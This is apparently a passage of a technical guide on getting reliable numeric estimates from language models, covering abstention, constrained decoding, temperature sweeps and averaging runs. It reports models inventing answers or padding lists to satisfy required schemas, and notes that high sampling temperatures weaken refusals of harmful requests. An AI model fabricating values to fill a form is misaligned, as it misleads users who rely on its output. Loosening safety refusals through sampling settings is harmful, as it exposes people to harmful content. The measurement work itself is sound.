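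Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever its wording. But one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so the models may have been expressing real doubt through the only option that allowed it.

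Three further results help to explain the abstentions:

- **Difficulty:** Models abstained more on questions that needed more steps of reasoning (correlation 0.32). Even on questions with one to three steps, the rate could exceed 20%.
- **Instruction tuning:** This is training on examples of instructions and good responses. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, it raised both accuracy and abstention. On the harder set, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention.
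- **Model size:** In the two largest Gemma 4 models, the tuned and untuned versions abstained at similar rates. The tuned models abstained less as they grew, while the untuned ones abstained more.

The abstentions were also persistent. When the researchers repeated the abandoned questions three times with the option present, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. Independent draws at the same overall rates would have given 8.2%. Temperature made little difference.

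The study may not apply directly to numeric estimates. On multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. In logic tests, "Unknown" can also mean that the given facts don't determine the answer, so choosing it may have been an ordinary reasoning mistake. The models' later responses almost always stated that the question had no answer, which is consistent with such a mistake.

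### Abstention that follows confidence

Other evidence suggests that abstention is useful because models abstain mainly on the questions they are least sure of. Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options, then asked them again with a fifth option for abstaining. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% on all questions in the first round. The probability it had assigned to its original answer predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty did.

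They also tested whether confidence causes abstention. In Gemma 3 27B, they identified a pattern of internal activity that separated confident answers from unconfident ones, then strengthened or weakened it while the model answered new questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest.

Even so, GPT-4o lost many correct answers while gaining about five points in accuracy. If the questions it still answered contributed 30.0 points of its original 63.7, as in the second test, it had originally answered about 60% of the skipped questions correctly. The prompt probably encouraged skipping by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option and adding that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

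The two studies are compatible, because confidence can determine which questions a model abstains on while the prompt and the training affect how many. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions. In Ling and colleagues' study, the models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of a separate set of questions for which that was the correct answer, far more often than on the answerable ones. An abstention is therefore evidence that a question is hard, but the abstention rate alone is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

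### What a required number hides

A developer can prevent most non-response with constrained decoding, which removes every token that the schema (the formal description of the reply) forbids before the decoder picks one. Suppose a model is about to write the value and assigns probabilities of 0.70 to null, 0.20 to 40 and 0.10 to 50. If the schema accepts only a number, the decoder removes null and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. The probability of 40 becomes 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, and that of 50 becomes 0.33.

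When constrained decoding blocks null, the measured non-response rate falls from 70% to zero, but the model has no more information about the meal. The application receives a valid number, with no sign that null was the most likely reply. Saynova and colleagues avoided constrained decoding partly because removing tokens can distort the distribution they wanted to study.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent an answer when a form requires one. The models saw a social media post with its counts of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in free text, in a schema that allowed null or "insufficient_evidence", or in a schema with required fields. The table shows the rate of invented reactions for some of the 13 models.

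| Model | Free text | Null or "insufficient_evidence" allowed | Answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers entirely when it was allowed to leave an answer empty. The nine open models in the test improved much less and still invented answers 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented none even when the fields were required, because it broke the format and explained in prose why it couldn't fill them in. A parser would record those refusals as malformed replies.

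In these tests, the schema appeared only in the prompt, so models could ignore it. Usman also enforced the schema with constrained decoding on five open models, keeping "insufficient_evidence" as a permitted value. All five still invented a reaction in every trial. Permitting a null value like this one helps only if the model gives it a reasonable probability.

Constrained decoding can also make models abstain less, even when abstaining is an allowed answer. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three small Qwen3 models on choosing a software tool for a request, or "None" if no tool fitted. Constraining the replies lowered accuracy on the "None" questions by up to 29.5 points, but raised it whenever a tool was needed. It also recovered 698 correct "None" answers, 545 of which had been unreadable in the free replies. Constrained decoding therefore repairs malformed replies, but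 it can also replace correct abstentions with wrong answers.

Forced answers can be hard to detect. *Padding to k* (2026) reports that models add entries to a list when the schema requires more items than the document contains. The padded lists fit the schema, and about half also pass a check that every entry appears in the document.

For numbers, the experiment by Jackson and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. When they instructed the chatbots to give a single probability, they got complete data, but the models still interpreted "common" differently, with averages ranging from 16.5% for Claude to 65.5% for Gemini.

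A schema that allows null and has a text field for the reason would preserve more information. For an unclear photo, a good reply would be {"carbs_g": null, "reason": "portion size not visible"}. Usman's tests with support tickets suggest why the text field matters. When the tickets described a customer's phone call but had no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because the mood field accepted only fixed categories. In the text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available. A number field, like a fixed category, leaves no room for a caveat. The program must read both fields, since a model could return a guess and put a caveat in the reason.

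*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) proposes a similar option for food data, in which the model can return the word DECLINE. The option needs testing because models may use it too rarely, as in Usman's study, or too often, as in Ling and colleagues'. A developer can check for both errors by mixing photos of weighed meals with photos that can't support an estimate, such as a closed lunchbox. Any number for the lunchbox is invented, and the model has probably abstained unnecessarily if it returns null for a clearly visible, weighed meal.

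## Choosing the temperature

Lowering the temperature usually narrows the spread of a model's estimates, but it can make refusals either more or less common. At a low enough setting, the model almost always refuses if its most likely first token begins a refusal, and almost never does if that token begins a number.

### How far the spread shrinks

In the earlier example, the easy meal had a 90% chance of an estimate of 40 grams and a 5% chance each of 35 and 45, and the hard meal had a 25% chance each of 20, 40, 60 and 80. If pᵢ is the probability of token i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

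pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities are squared and rescaled to sum to one. For the easy meal, the squares are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025, and after rescaling 40 grams has a probability of 99.4%. The standard deviation falls from 1.6 grams to 0.4 grams. For the hard meal, the four probabilities are equal, so squaring and rescaling leaves them unchanged and the standard deviation stays at 22.4 grams.

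Exact ties are rare, so the table also includes a third meal, for which the model is slightly more likely to answer 40 grams (28%) than 20, 60 or 80 grams (24% each).

| Meal | SD at T = 1 | SD at T = 0.5 | SD at T = 0.1 | SD under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.6 | 0.4 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| Hard, slight preference | 22.0 | 21.6 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Hard, exact tie | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | depends on how the tie breaks |

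Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the spread for the easy meal and almost none for the other two. The spread for the third meal shrinks mainly below 0.1, where the decoder almost always chooses 40 grams. The model's own probability for 40 grams is still only slightly higher than for other amounts, so the answers are steadier because of the decoder, not because of better knowledge of the meal.

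A lower temperature can widen the spread of scores. Suppose a model scores a statement from 0 to 100, with a 35% probability of giving 0, 35% of giving 100, and 10% each of giving 20, 50 and 80. The standard deviation is 43.9 points at T = 1 and 47.9 at T = 0.5, because the lower temperature moves probability from the middle scores to the two extremes.

The same temperature also affects some models much more than others. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) had models classify the release notes of app updates and the ideas in product reviews, three times at each temperature. GPT-4.1 was about 97% consistent on the release notes at both 0 and 1.5. Mistral Large's consistency fell from 97% to 83% on the same task, and from 91% to 61% on the reviews.

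*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports a similar contrast among six newer models that simulated people's survey answers. It measures the ratio of the spread of the simulated answers to the spread of real ones. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.5, this ratio moved by at most 0.025 for three of the models, but for Qwen3.5-9B on one survey it rose from 0.81 to 1.09. Although the ratio measures spread across simulated people rather than repeated runs, these results suggest that a temperature that works well for one model may do little for another.

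### Refusals in a one-token model

A simplified example shows when a lower temperature should produce more refusals. Suppose the whole reply is one token, either a number or a refusal, and the refusal has a 30% probability at T = 1. The table shows how often the model refuses at lower temperatures, depending on how the other 70% is divided among the numbers.

| Probabilities of the numbers at T = 1 | Refusals at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T = 0.1 |
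|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers with 7% each | 30% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| One with 65%, one with 5% | 30% | 17% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| One with 35%, seven with 5% each | 30% | 39% | 35% | 18% |

If a model at T = 1 refuses 30% of the time and gives each of ten numbers 7% of the time, refusal is the most likely single response, even though the model gives a number 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before renormalizing, so the refusal's 0.3 becomes 0.09 and each number's 0.07 becomes 0.0049. The ten numbers together have 0.049, so the refusal's share rises to 0.09 / 0.139, or 65%.

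When one number has 65%, that number is the mode and squaring favours it. Refusals fall to 0.09 / 0.515, or 17%.

In the last row, refusals rise and then fall as the temperature is reduced. A refusal is more likely than most of the numbers but slightly less likely than the top one. After a moderate reduction, the model rarely produces the seven unlikely numbers, so refusals make up a larger share of the answers. A larger reduction also widens the gap between the top number and the refusal, which makes refusals less frequent.

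There is a simple test for the effect of a small reduction from T = 1. If r is the probability of a refusal, refusals increase when

ln r > Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where the sum runs over all the tokens, including the refusal. In the last row, ln 0.3 is −1.20 and the sum is −1.78, so refusals increase at first. For the limit at zero, all that matters is whether the refusal is more likely than the single most likely number.

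The claimed trade-off therefore holds in this model when the numbers are scattered, as they are on many hard items, but not when one number is clearly more common than the others.

### Where the refusal appears in the reply

The one-token model fits a JSON reply that allows `null`. After `{"carbs_g":`, the language model chooses between `null` and the first token of each possible number, so `null` competes with each of those tokens separately. `null` is strictly an abstention, not a refusal, but the arithmetic is the same.

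For the same meal and the same starting rate of refusal, lowering the temperature would make null more frequent but refusals in prose rarer. With prose refusals, the model chooses between an opening bracket, which leads to a number, and a word such as "I", which leads to "I can't estimate this". All ten numbers come after the same bracket, so the bracket has their combined probability of 70%. At T = 0.5 prose refusals fall from 30% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 16%, and at T = 0.25 they fall to 3%.

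The refusal rate also depends on how the refusals are worded, because temperature acts on tokens, and refusals that open with different words count as separate options. If the 30% is split equally among three opening words that compete directly with the ten numbers, the refusal rate rises to 38% at T = 0.5 and 56% at T = 0.25, compared with 65% and 97% when all refusals open with the same word.

### When the model reasons first

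The one-token model doesn't apply to long reasoning, because temperature also affects the reasoning, which may already determine the answer. Suppose the language model writes early on either that the bowl looks like a standard size (60% of runs) or that its size is unclear (40%). In the first case it always gives a number, and in the second it returns null 75% of the time. The overall null rate is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%, as before.

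At T = 0.5 the model writes that the size is unclear in 31% of runs and then returns null in 90% of those, so it returns null in 28% of runs overall. The overall null rate falls to 16% at T = 0.25 and to zero under greedy decoding. These rates don't depend on how scattered the numbers are, whereas the one-token model would have given a null rate of 97% at T = 0.25 with ten scattered numbers.

A real trace contains hundreds of choices like this one. A developer who uses a reasoning model can't work out the share of nulls at T = 0.5 from the share at T = 1 alone, and has to measure it.

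Low temperatures can also trap a model in a loop, in which it repeats the same phrase or calculation. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that greedy and low-temperature decoding can produce repetitive text. Suppose that at T = 1 the model has a 10% chance of moving on after each repetition. It then has a 65% chance of leaving the loop within ten repetitions. At T = 0.5, the chance after each repetition falls to 1.2%, and the chance of leaving within ten falls to about 12%. Under greedy decoding, the model never leaves the loop unless the probabilities change as the text grows.

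A model stuck in a loop can repeat itself until the reply reaches its length limit, without ever giving a number. Lowering the temperature could therefore increase non-response even if the model never refuses. A developer can recognise this by the length-limit flag and the repeated text at the end of the reply. Raising the length limit would only make the loop longer.

### GPT-4's truth scores at three temperatures

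Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) measured both spread and missing answers in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*. They asked GPT-4 to rate the truth of 1,267 political statements from 0 to 100 and to reply with only the number. The model rated each statement ten times at each temperature.

| Result | T = 1.0 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean standard deviation per statement | 7.7 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
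| Largest standard deviation | 40.7 | 48.3 | 51.6 |
| Statements whose scores differed by more than 50 points | 40 | 11 | 5 |
| Statements with at least one non-numeric reply | 129 | 108 | 95 |
| Accuracy as a true-or-false classifier | 66.5% | 67.4% | 67.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the typical spread by about 70%, and accuracy rose slightly. Some variation remained at 0, as it did in tests with repeated photographs by Diabettech and by Wang and colleagues.

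The largest standard deviation moved in the opposite direction. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that this could be noise, or that at low temperatures the model follows the instruction to give a number even when it is confused. Ten scores split six to four between 0 and 100 have a standard deviation of 51.6, and a seven-to-three split gives 48.3, so GPT-4 was probably switching between "definitely false" and "definitely true" on its least steady statement at temperature zero. This would fit the earlier example in which a lower temperature removes the middle scores, but the largest standard deviation comes from only one statement at each temperature.

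Fewer statements received a non-numeric reply at lower temperatures, which seems to contradict the trade-off. These replies were mostly refusals or explanations, often for good reason. In a separate single pass at T = 0.5, 69 statements received no score. One of the researchers checked them and found that none could be judged without more context. Some were only headlines, such as "On redistricting".

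Of the 95 statements that got a non-numeric reply at temperature 0, 94 also got one at temperature 1. Pelrine and colleagues therefore suggest that a higher temperature may better reveal which statements the model can't judge. When they excluded every statement with a non-numeric reply at either temperature, accuracy at temperature 0 rose from 67.9% to 69.6%.

### Fewer failing items but more failing calls

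The count of statements that ever received a non-numeric reply doesn't show how many calls failed. Suppose a model refuses ten items 60% of the time and another ten items 10% of the time. The per-call refusal rate is 35%. In ten runs, the number of items expected to fail at least once is

10 × (1 − 0.4¹⁰) + 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 10.0 + 6.5 = 16.5

If each item has only one possible response other than a refusal, then under greedy decoding the first ten items always fail and the other ten never do. The number of items that ever fail drops from 16.5 to 10, but the share of calls that fail rises from 35% to 50%. Someone who looked only at the item count would wrongly conclude that lowering the temperature had reduced refusals.

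GPT-4's failure rate could have either risen or fallen with temperature. At temperature zero, the rate per call was between 0.7%, if each of the 95 statements failed only once, and 7.5%, if each failed all ten times. At a temperature of 1, the same limits are 1.0% and 10.2%.

The single pass at T = 0.5 lost 69 of 1,267 scores, a per-call failure rate of 5.4%, although 108 statements failed at least once in ten runs at that temperature. If the 95 statements that failed at T = 0 did so in more than 73% of their runs on average (69 / 95), the per-call rate was higher there than in the single pass. This is quite possible, because replies at zero change little between runs, but the table doesn't include the per-call counts needed to check it.

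Refusal decisions vary more between runs at higher temperatures, so an "ever failed" count rises with temperature. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A second model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, the label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of the changes at temperature 0 occurred because the labelling model could label identical text differently. The requests were for harmful content, not numeric estimates, so the rates themselves don't apply to estimation.

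### Do other temperature sweeps support the trade-off?

A direct test would count failed calls on a numeric task at several temperatures. The closest example is a Bank of England paper, *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025). GPT-3.5 answered a survey about prices while posing as people with the age, income and other characteristics of real respondents. It chose a range for inflation over the past year, such as a rise of 13% to 14%, and the researchers converted the range to its midpoint. This table covers some of the seven temperatures they tested.

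| Temperature | Missing answers | Average answer | Standard deviation across simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.7% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10.3% | 4.5 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 9.9% | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 49 | 9.1% | 5.6 |

Missing answers appeared only above a temperature of 1. In a second sample at 1.5, the model failed to answer 13 times when asked about current inflation, and 44, 84 and 102 times when asked about inflation one, two and five years ahead. Anesti and colleagues could not explain why missing answers increased with the time horizon, but they suggest that longer horizons make the question logically harder, which makes the instructions harder to follow.

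*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which also simulated survey respondents, likewise reports that variance and the number of invalid replies rose with temperature. Invalid replies increased more steeply for OpinionGPT than for a model given a description of each person in the prompt. Nowak and colleagues also found that replies departed from the required format more often at higher temperatures. In Ling and colleagues' logic tests, abstention changed little with temperature.

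None of these sweeps supports the trade-off. Pelrine and colleagues' item count doesn't support it either, although the per-call rate behind that count could have risen or fallen. At high temperatures, the model mostly fails by breaking the format or writing nonsense, rather than by declining to answer.

This evidence doesn't rule out the trade-off, because the studies rarely tested the conditions in which it should appear. In the inflation survey, GPT-3.5 gave no missing answers at or below a temperature of 1, so the survey couldn't show whether lowering the temperature increases an existing refusal rate. A proper test would use hard items, allow null, and start from a refusal rate of perhaps 10% to 40% at a temperature of 1. It would count every failed call and separately analyze items on which the numbers were scattered and items on which one number was more common than the rest. The same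 test could compare null with refusals in prose to see whether their rates change in opposite directions as the temperature falls.

### What goes wrong above 1.5

Temperatures well above 1 often prevent a model from finishing a numeric task. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used models in place of human participants in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. They ran Qwen-32B at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0, with several settings of top-p and similar limits on unlikely tokens, making more than four million calls in total. Above 1.5, the share of runs that produced valid numbers for every part of an experiment often dropped sharply.

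That completion rate measures whole runs, not individual calls. The researchers allowed three attempts at each decision and marked a run as incomplete if all three failed. In one experiment, each participant places an order on 25 consecutive days. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, a simulated participant completes all 25 days with probability (1 − f³)²⁵.

| Failure rate per attempt | Chance of completing 25 decisions |
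|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 4% |

A steady increase in failed calls can therefore look like a sudden collapse. Retries hide the failures at first, but once the retries fail too, each additional decision adds another chance for the whole task to fail. The same would happen in an app that needs a separate estimate for each of several foods before it can show a total.

Zhang and colleagues tried high temperatures because people's decisions vary widely, while the model's answers clustered on a few values at lower settings. In the runs that finished, raising the temperature generally brought the simulated distribution closer to the human one. The carbohydrate content of one bowl of rice has a single true value, so more varied estimates have no such benefit.

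The exact limit differs between models and tasks. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports erratic and nonsensical replies above 1.8 in a simulation of 1,000 decisions about buying nappies at each temperature. Anesti and colleagues stopped at 1.5 because above that GPT-3.5 often returned random strings or caused an error after a long delay. Nowak and colleagues could no longer identify the labels in many replies at 2.0 and left those results out.

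High temperatures also weaken refusals of harmful requests, as Howard and colleagues found in seven open models. They suggest checking whether greedy decoding would refuse before sampling at a high temperature. The result fits the one-token model, because they looked at requests that each model refused under greedy decoding, so a change in temperature could only preserve the refusal or lose it. Their measurement doesn't show how often a model answers at temperature zero but refuses at a higher one.

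### Temperature also changes the average

In the inflation survey, the average answer fell from 10.8% to 9.1% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. Real respondents averaged about 8.7%, and official inflation was 9.3%, so the highest temperature gave the most accurate average but also the widest spread. A developer who chose the temperature only to minimize spread would have picked 0 and got a less accurate average.

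The better average doesn't mean the model became better at the task. At high temperatures its choices are more random, which pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, and the true value probably happened to lie in that direction. Other results became less realistic. Expectations for one and five years ahead had a correlation of 0.50 among real respondents, compared with 0.64 in the model's answers at temperature zero and 0.20 at 1.5. Anesti and colleagues used temperature zero for most of their later analysis.

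*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also reports that lowering the temperature increased the average error, here in predicting how people in different countries answer survey questions. This happened with every type of prompt tested. A temperature of 0.3, which earlier researchers had used, did worse than the default. The model was predicting the average of many people's answers, and always giving the most likely answer leaves out the less likely ones that also contribute to that average.

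The same argument can apply to an estimate with one true value. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to 50 grams and 20% each to 60, 70 and 80 grams. The mean at T = 1 is 62 grams, but greedy decoding always returns 50. If the meal contains 62 grams, the estimates at T = 1 are unbiased, while greedy decoding is always 12 grams too low. A single call at T = 1 still has a root-mean-square error of 11.7 grams, so the two settings have almost the same typical error but very different spreads.

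An average over many items can hide changes in individual answers. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that the means and standard deviations of three survey scores barely changed across three temperatures. But the correlations between simulated people's scores at 0.5 and the same people's scores at the other temperatures ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, and the lower ones mostly occurred at 1.0. Such changes may not matter to a researcher who needs only the overall distribution, but they do matter in a carbohydrate app, where each user acts on one answer.

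### Models that restrict the setting

Some reasoning models, such as Claude Opus 5, accept only the default temperature. Where the temperature can be changed, the range can vary between models. Nowak and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Claude models they used allowed temperatures up to 1, while many others allowed up to 2. A newer model from the same provider may have different rules, so it helps to check the documentation for the exact model version.

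A provider could also accept any temperature and ignore it, which is harder to detect because the request succeeds. One check is to ask for a random whole number from 1 to 100, about 50 times each at the lowest and highest permitted temperatures. If the setting works, the numbers should usually cluster more at the low temperature. If the two sets look the same, something between the developer and the model may be dropping the setting. This result is only suggestive, because a model may be so likely to give one number that even the highest temperature hardly changes its answers.

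If a model's temperature can't be changed, its reasoning effort may still be adjustable. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* tested this with GPT-5.4-nano and gpt-oss-20b on two surveys each. Raising the reasoning effort from the default to high lowered the ratio of simulated to human spread in all four cases, by 0.07 to 0.17. At most 1.6% of the answers in any setting were unreadable. More reasoning may therefore narrow the spread without losing many answers, but the test measured differences between simulated people, so the result may not hold for repeated estimates of one item.

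### A sweep on real items

Since neither the formula nor the published sweeps can predict the result for a particular system, the developer should try several temperatures on the items the system will handle. Three or four values are enough to start, such as the lowest permitted, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, plus the provider's default if it is not among them. There is little reason to go above 1 for estimation. Everything else should stay the same, as in the repeat-run test.

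The items should cover a range of difficulty, as in that test, and include a few that nobody could answer, such as the closed lunchbox. The developer should count refusals on those separately, because refusing is correct there. The calls at different temperatures should also run in random order. If all the calls at 0 ran on Monday and all those at 1 on Friday, a change in the provider's servers could look like an effect of temperature.

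For each temperature, the developer should plot three results together:

- the spread between runs, for each item
- the error, where the true value is known
- the per-call non-response rate, divided by cause

Refusals on hard items can make the first two results look better than they are, so the developer should also compare the temperatures using only the items for which the model gave a number at every temperature.

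The final choice depends on what each kind of failure costs. The figures below are invented, for a carbohydrate app.

| Temperature | Mean SD (g) | Missing answers per 100 calls | Errors over 20 g per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 12 |

If the app calculates insulin doses, a large error might be as bad as ten missing answers, because a user who gets no answer can still count the carbohydrates by hand. By that measure, 100 calls produce the equivalent of 9 + 10 × 7 = 79 missing answers at temperature zero, 86 at 0.5 and 125 at 1, so zero is the best choice. If the app only keeps a rough food diary and a large error is no worse than a missing answer, the totals are 16, 14 and 17, and 0.5 is slightly better than zero.

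Confirming a small difference in non-response rate between two temperatures takes many calls. For a gap between 9% and 5% to reach two standard errors, the developer needs about 320 independent calls at each temperature. Runs on the same item tend to succeed or fail together, so 320 calls spread over 100 items are much more informative than 320 calls on five items.

The developer should include failed runs when comparing settings. When Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for the best combination of temperature and other settings, they gave each failed combination the worst score seen so far among the valid ones. Without this rule, the search could have kept returning to settings that looked good only in the few runs that finished.

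Choosing the best of several temperatures also makes the winner look slightly better than it is, because chance helps decide which one wins. A second test on new items gives a fairer figure. If the leading settings still perform about the same, the provider's default is a reasonable choice, since a later model may not accept any other temperature.

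## Combining several runs into one estimate

Averaging several runs reduces the random variation in an estimate, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the runs share. So it helps more when more of the error comes from variation between runs.

### What averaging removes

The expected squared error of a single run is its squared bias plus its variance. Let t be the true value, b the bias and σ the standard deviation of single runs. Ȳ, the mean of n independent runs, has the same bias, but its variance is only σ²/n. Its expected squared error is therefore

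E[(Ȳ − t)²] = b² + σ² / n

Suppose the bias is 10 grams and the standard deviation is 20 grams. The typical error is the square root of the sum.

| Runs | Bias squared | Variance of the mean | Typical error (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 25 | 100 | 16 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 10.2 |

Going from one run to five reduces the error by 9 grams, and the next twenty runs reduce it by less than 3. Bias and random variation between runs contribute equally to the error at (σ/b)² runs, which is four in this example. With more runs, most of the remaining error is bias.

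In Li's study of weighed meals, variation between runs made up roughly 2% to 20% of the squared error, so averaging an unlimited number of runs would have reduced the typical error by only about 1% to 11%.

It also helps to know how far the average would move if someone repeated the whole test. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use a prediction interval for this. If n runs have a mean of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the mean of m new runs should fall within this range 95% of the time:

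x̄ ± c × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

The constant c comes from Student's t-distribution and is 2.26 for ten runs. If ten runs average 50 grams with a standard deviation of 10, the average of ten more should lie between about 40 and 60, and a single new run between about 26 and 74. The formula assumes that the answers roughly follow a bell curve. It predicts what the model will return, which may be far from the true value.

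Blackwell and colleagues found that three repeats were usually enough to estimate a model's test score reliably at temperature zero with a fixed seed. But each score was already an average over 100 or 5,760 questions, so this doesn't show how many runs are needed to get a reliable estimate for a single meal.

### Which average to use

The mean is only one way to combine runs. The median is the middle value. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the runs at each end, here the lowest and the highest. The geometric mean of ten runs is the tenth root of their product. The table compares them on two invented sets of ten runs:

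- **Skewed:** 40, 42, 44, 45, 46, 48, 50, 55, 70, 160
- **Two clusters:** 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42, 78, 80, 80, 82

| Average | Skewed (g) | Two clusters (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 56 |
| Median | 47 | 41.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 50 | 55 |
| Geometric mean | 54.4 | 52.8 |

In the skewed set, the single run of 160 raises the mean from 49 to 60. The median would stay at 47 even if that run had returned 1,600. The geometric mean lies between the median and the mean because it treats doubling and halving as errors of equal size. It suits estimates whose errors multiply, as when a model misjudges a portion size, but a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

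If the model returned 160 because it misread the photo, the median is safer. But if that was the only run to account for the bowl's unusual depth, the median discards the best answer. The only way to find out which average works best for a given task is to test them on items with known true values.

The choice between mean and median also depends on how the estimate will be used. The mean of a total equals the sum of the means, but medians don't add up this way. Someone who sums estimates over many items, such as the expected cost of many possible accidents, usually needs means, because rare large values can make up much of the total.

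The two clusters are harder to summarise. The mean is 56 grams, which is 14 grams from the nearest run. As with the package of two servings, the mean may be wrong under both readings of the question. Trimming hardly helps, because neither cluster is an outlier.

The median of 41.5 is at least close to one of the model's answers, but it is unstable. If 60% of all runs fall in the lower cluster, the median of ten new runs would land in the lower cluster 63% of the time and in the upper one 17% of the time. In the other 20%, the runs would split five and five, and the median would fall in the gap. It is better to report both clusters with their counts, or to reword the prompt to allow only one reading.

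### Reading the probabilities instead of sampling

Sampling estimates a distribution that the model has already computed. If the provider returns the token probabilities, a developer can use them directly. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, do this for ratings of words. In their example, a model rates how familiar the word "zucchini" is from 1 to 5, with a probability of 0.12 for a 3, 0.45 for a 4 and 0.43 for a 5. The weighted average is

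0.12 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.43 × 5 = 4.31

Greedy decoding would return 4 every time. Sampled ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.67, so estimating their average with a standard error of 0.05 would take around 180 runs.

The calculation is more complicated when the model writes some text before its answer, because that text differs between runs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* handles this by finding the first token that settles the answer and recording the probabilities of the permitted answers at that point, rescaled to sum to one. It calls the result "model belief", but takes no position on whether models have beliefs.

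Let q be the probability of a particular answer in one run, given the text the model has already written. Over many runs, the average of q equals the share of runs that give this answer, because each run picks the answer with exactly that probability. But q varies less than the recorded answers, which are all 0 or 1:

variance of recorded answers = variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

The last term comes from the final random draw, and recording q removes it. Suppose q is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.5 in the other half, so that its average is 0.7. The variance of the recorded answers is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the variance of q is 0.04. Averaging recorded probabilities instead of recorded answers therefore takes about a fifth as many runs to reach the same precision.

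The study tested the method by having GPT-4o choose between two brands of nappies, or neither, at 16 different prices for one of the brands. It did 1,000 runs per price at a temperature of 1 and estimated how strongly demand fell as the price rose. To get within 10% of the full-sample result with 95% confidence, it needed 5 runs per price using probabilities and 93 using recorded choices. To get within 5%, it needed 16 using probabilities and 383 using recorded choices. The reduction was smaller with the newer GPT-5.2, where using probabilities required about one-sixth as many runs.

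Several limits apply to numeric estimates:

- **Reasoning:** If a long text has already determined the number, q is close to 0 or 1 in every run. The last term in the formula is then almost zero, and the method saves very little. The developer still has to sample many reasoning texts.
- **Numbers with several tokens:** If the model writes 125 as three tokens, the first set of probabilities covers only the first digit. The full distribution requires following every likely first digit to its possible endings, which is practical mainly with an open model. Conde and colleagues note that decimals cause the same difficulty.
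- **Hidden probabilities:** Some providers return none. The OpenAI interface used in the nappy study returned at most the top 20 tokens, which is plenty for three choices but may be too few for a wide range of grams.
- **Temperature:** The proof requires a temperature of 1 and no top-p cut-off. At other temperatures the preceding text comes from a different distribution, so even the recorded probabilities can be biased.

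Asking the model to state its own probabilities is not a substitute, because in the study's test with GPT-4o, the stated probabilities gave a markedly different demand curve from the one implied by the model's choices. A probability-weighted estimate, like any average, also keeps the model's bias.

### Repeats that agree and wordings that do not

An average can be very stable across runs and still depend on how the question is worded. Tian's audit of how seven models rate humans and AI systems measured stability across both runs and wordings. Each question had four wordings in English and four in Chinese, and the models answered every prompt five or eight times at a temperature of 0.7.

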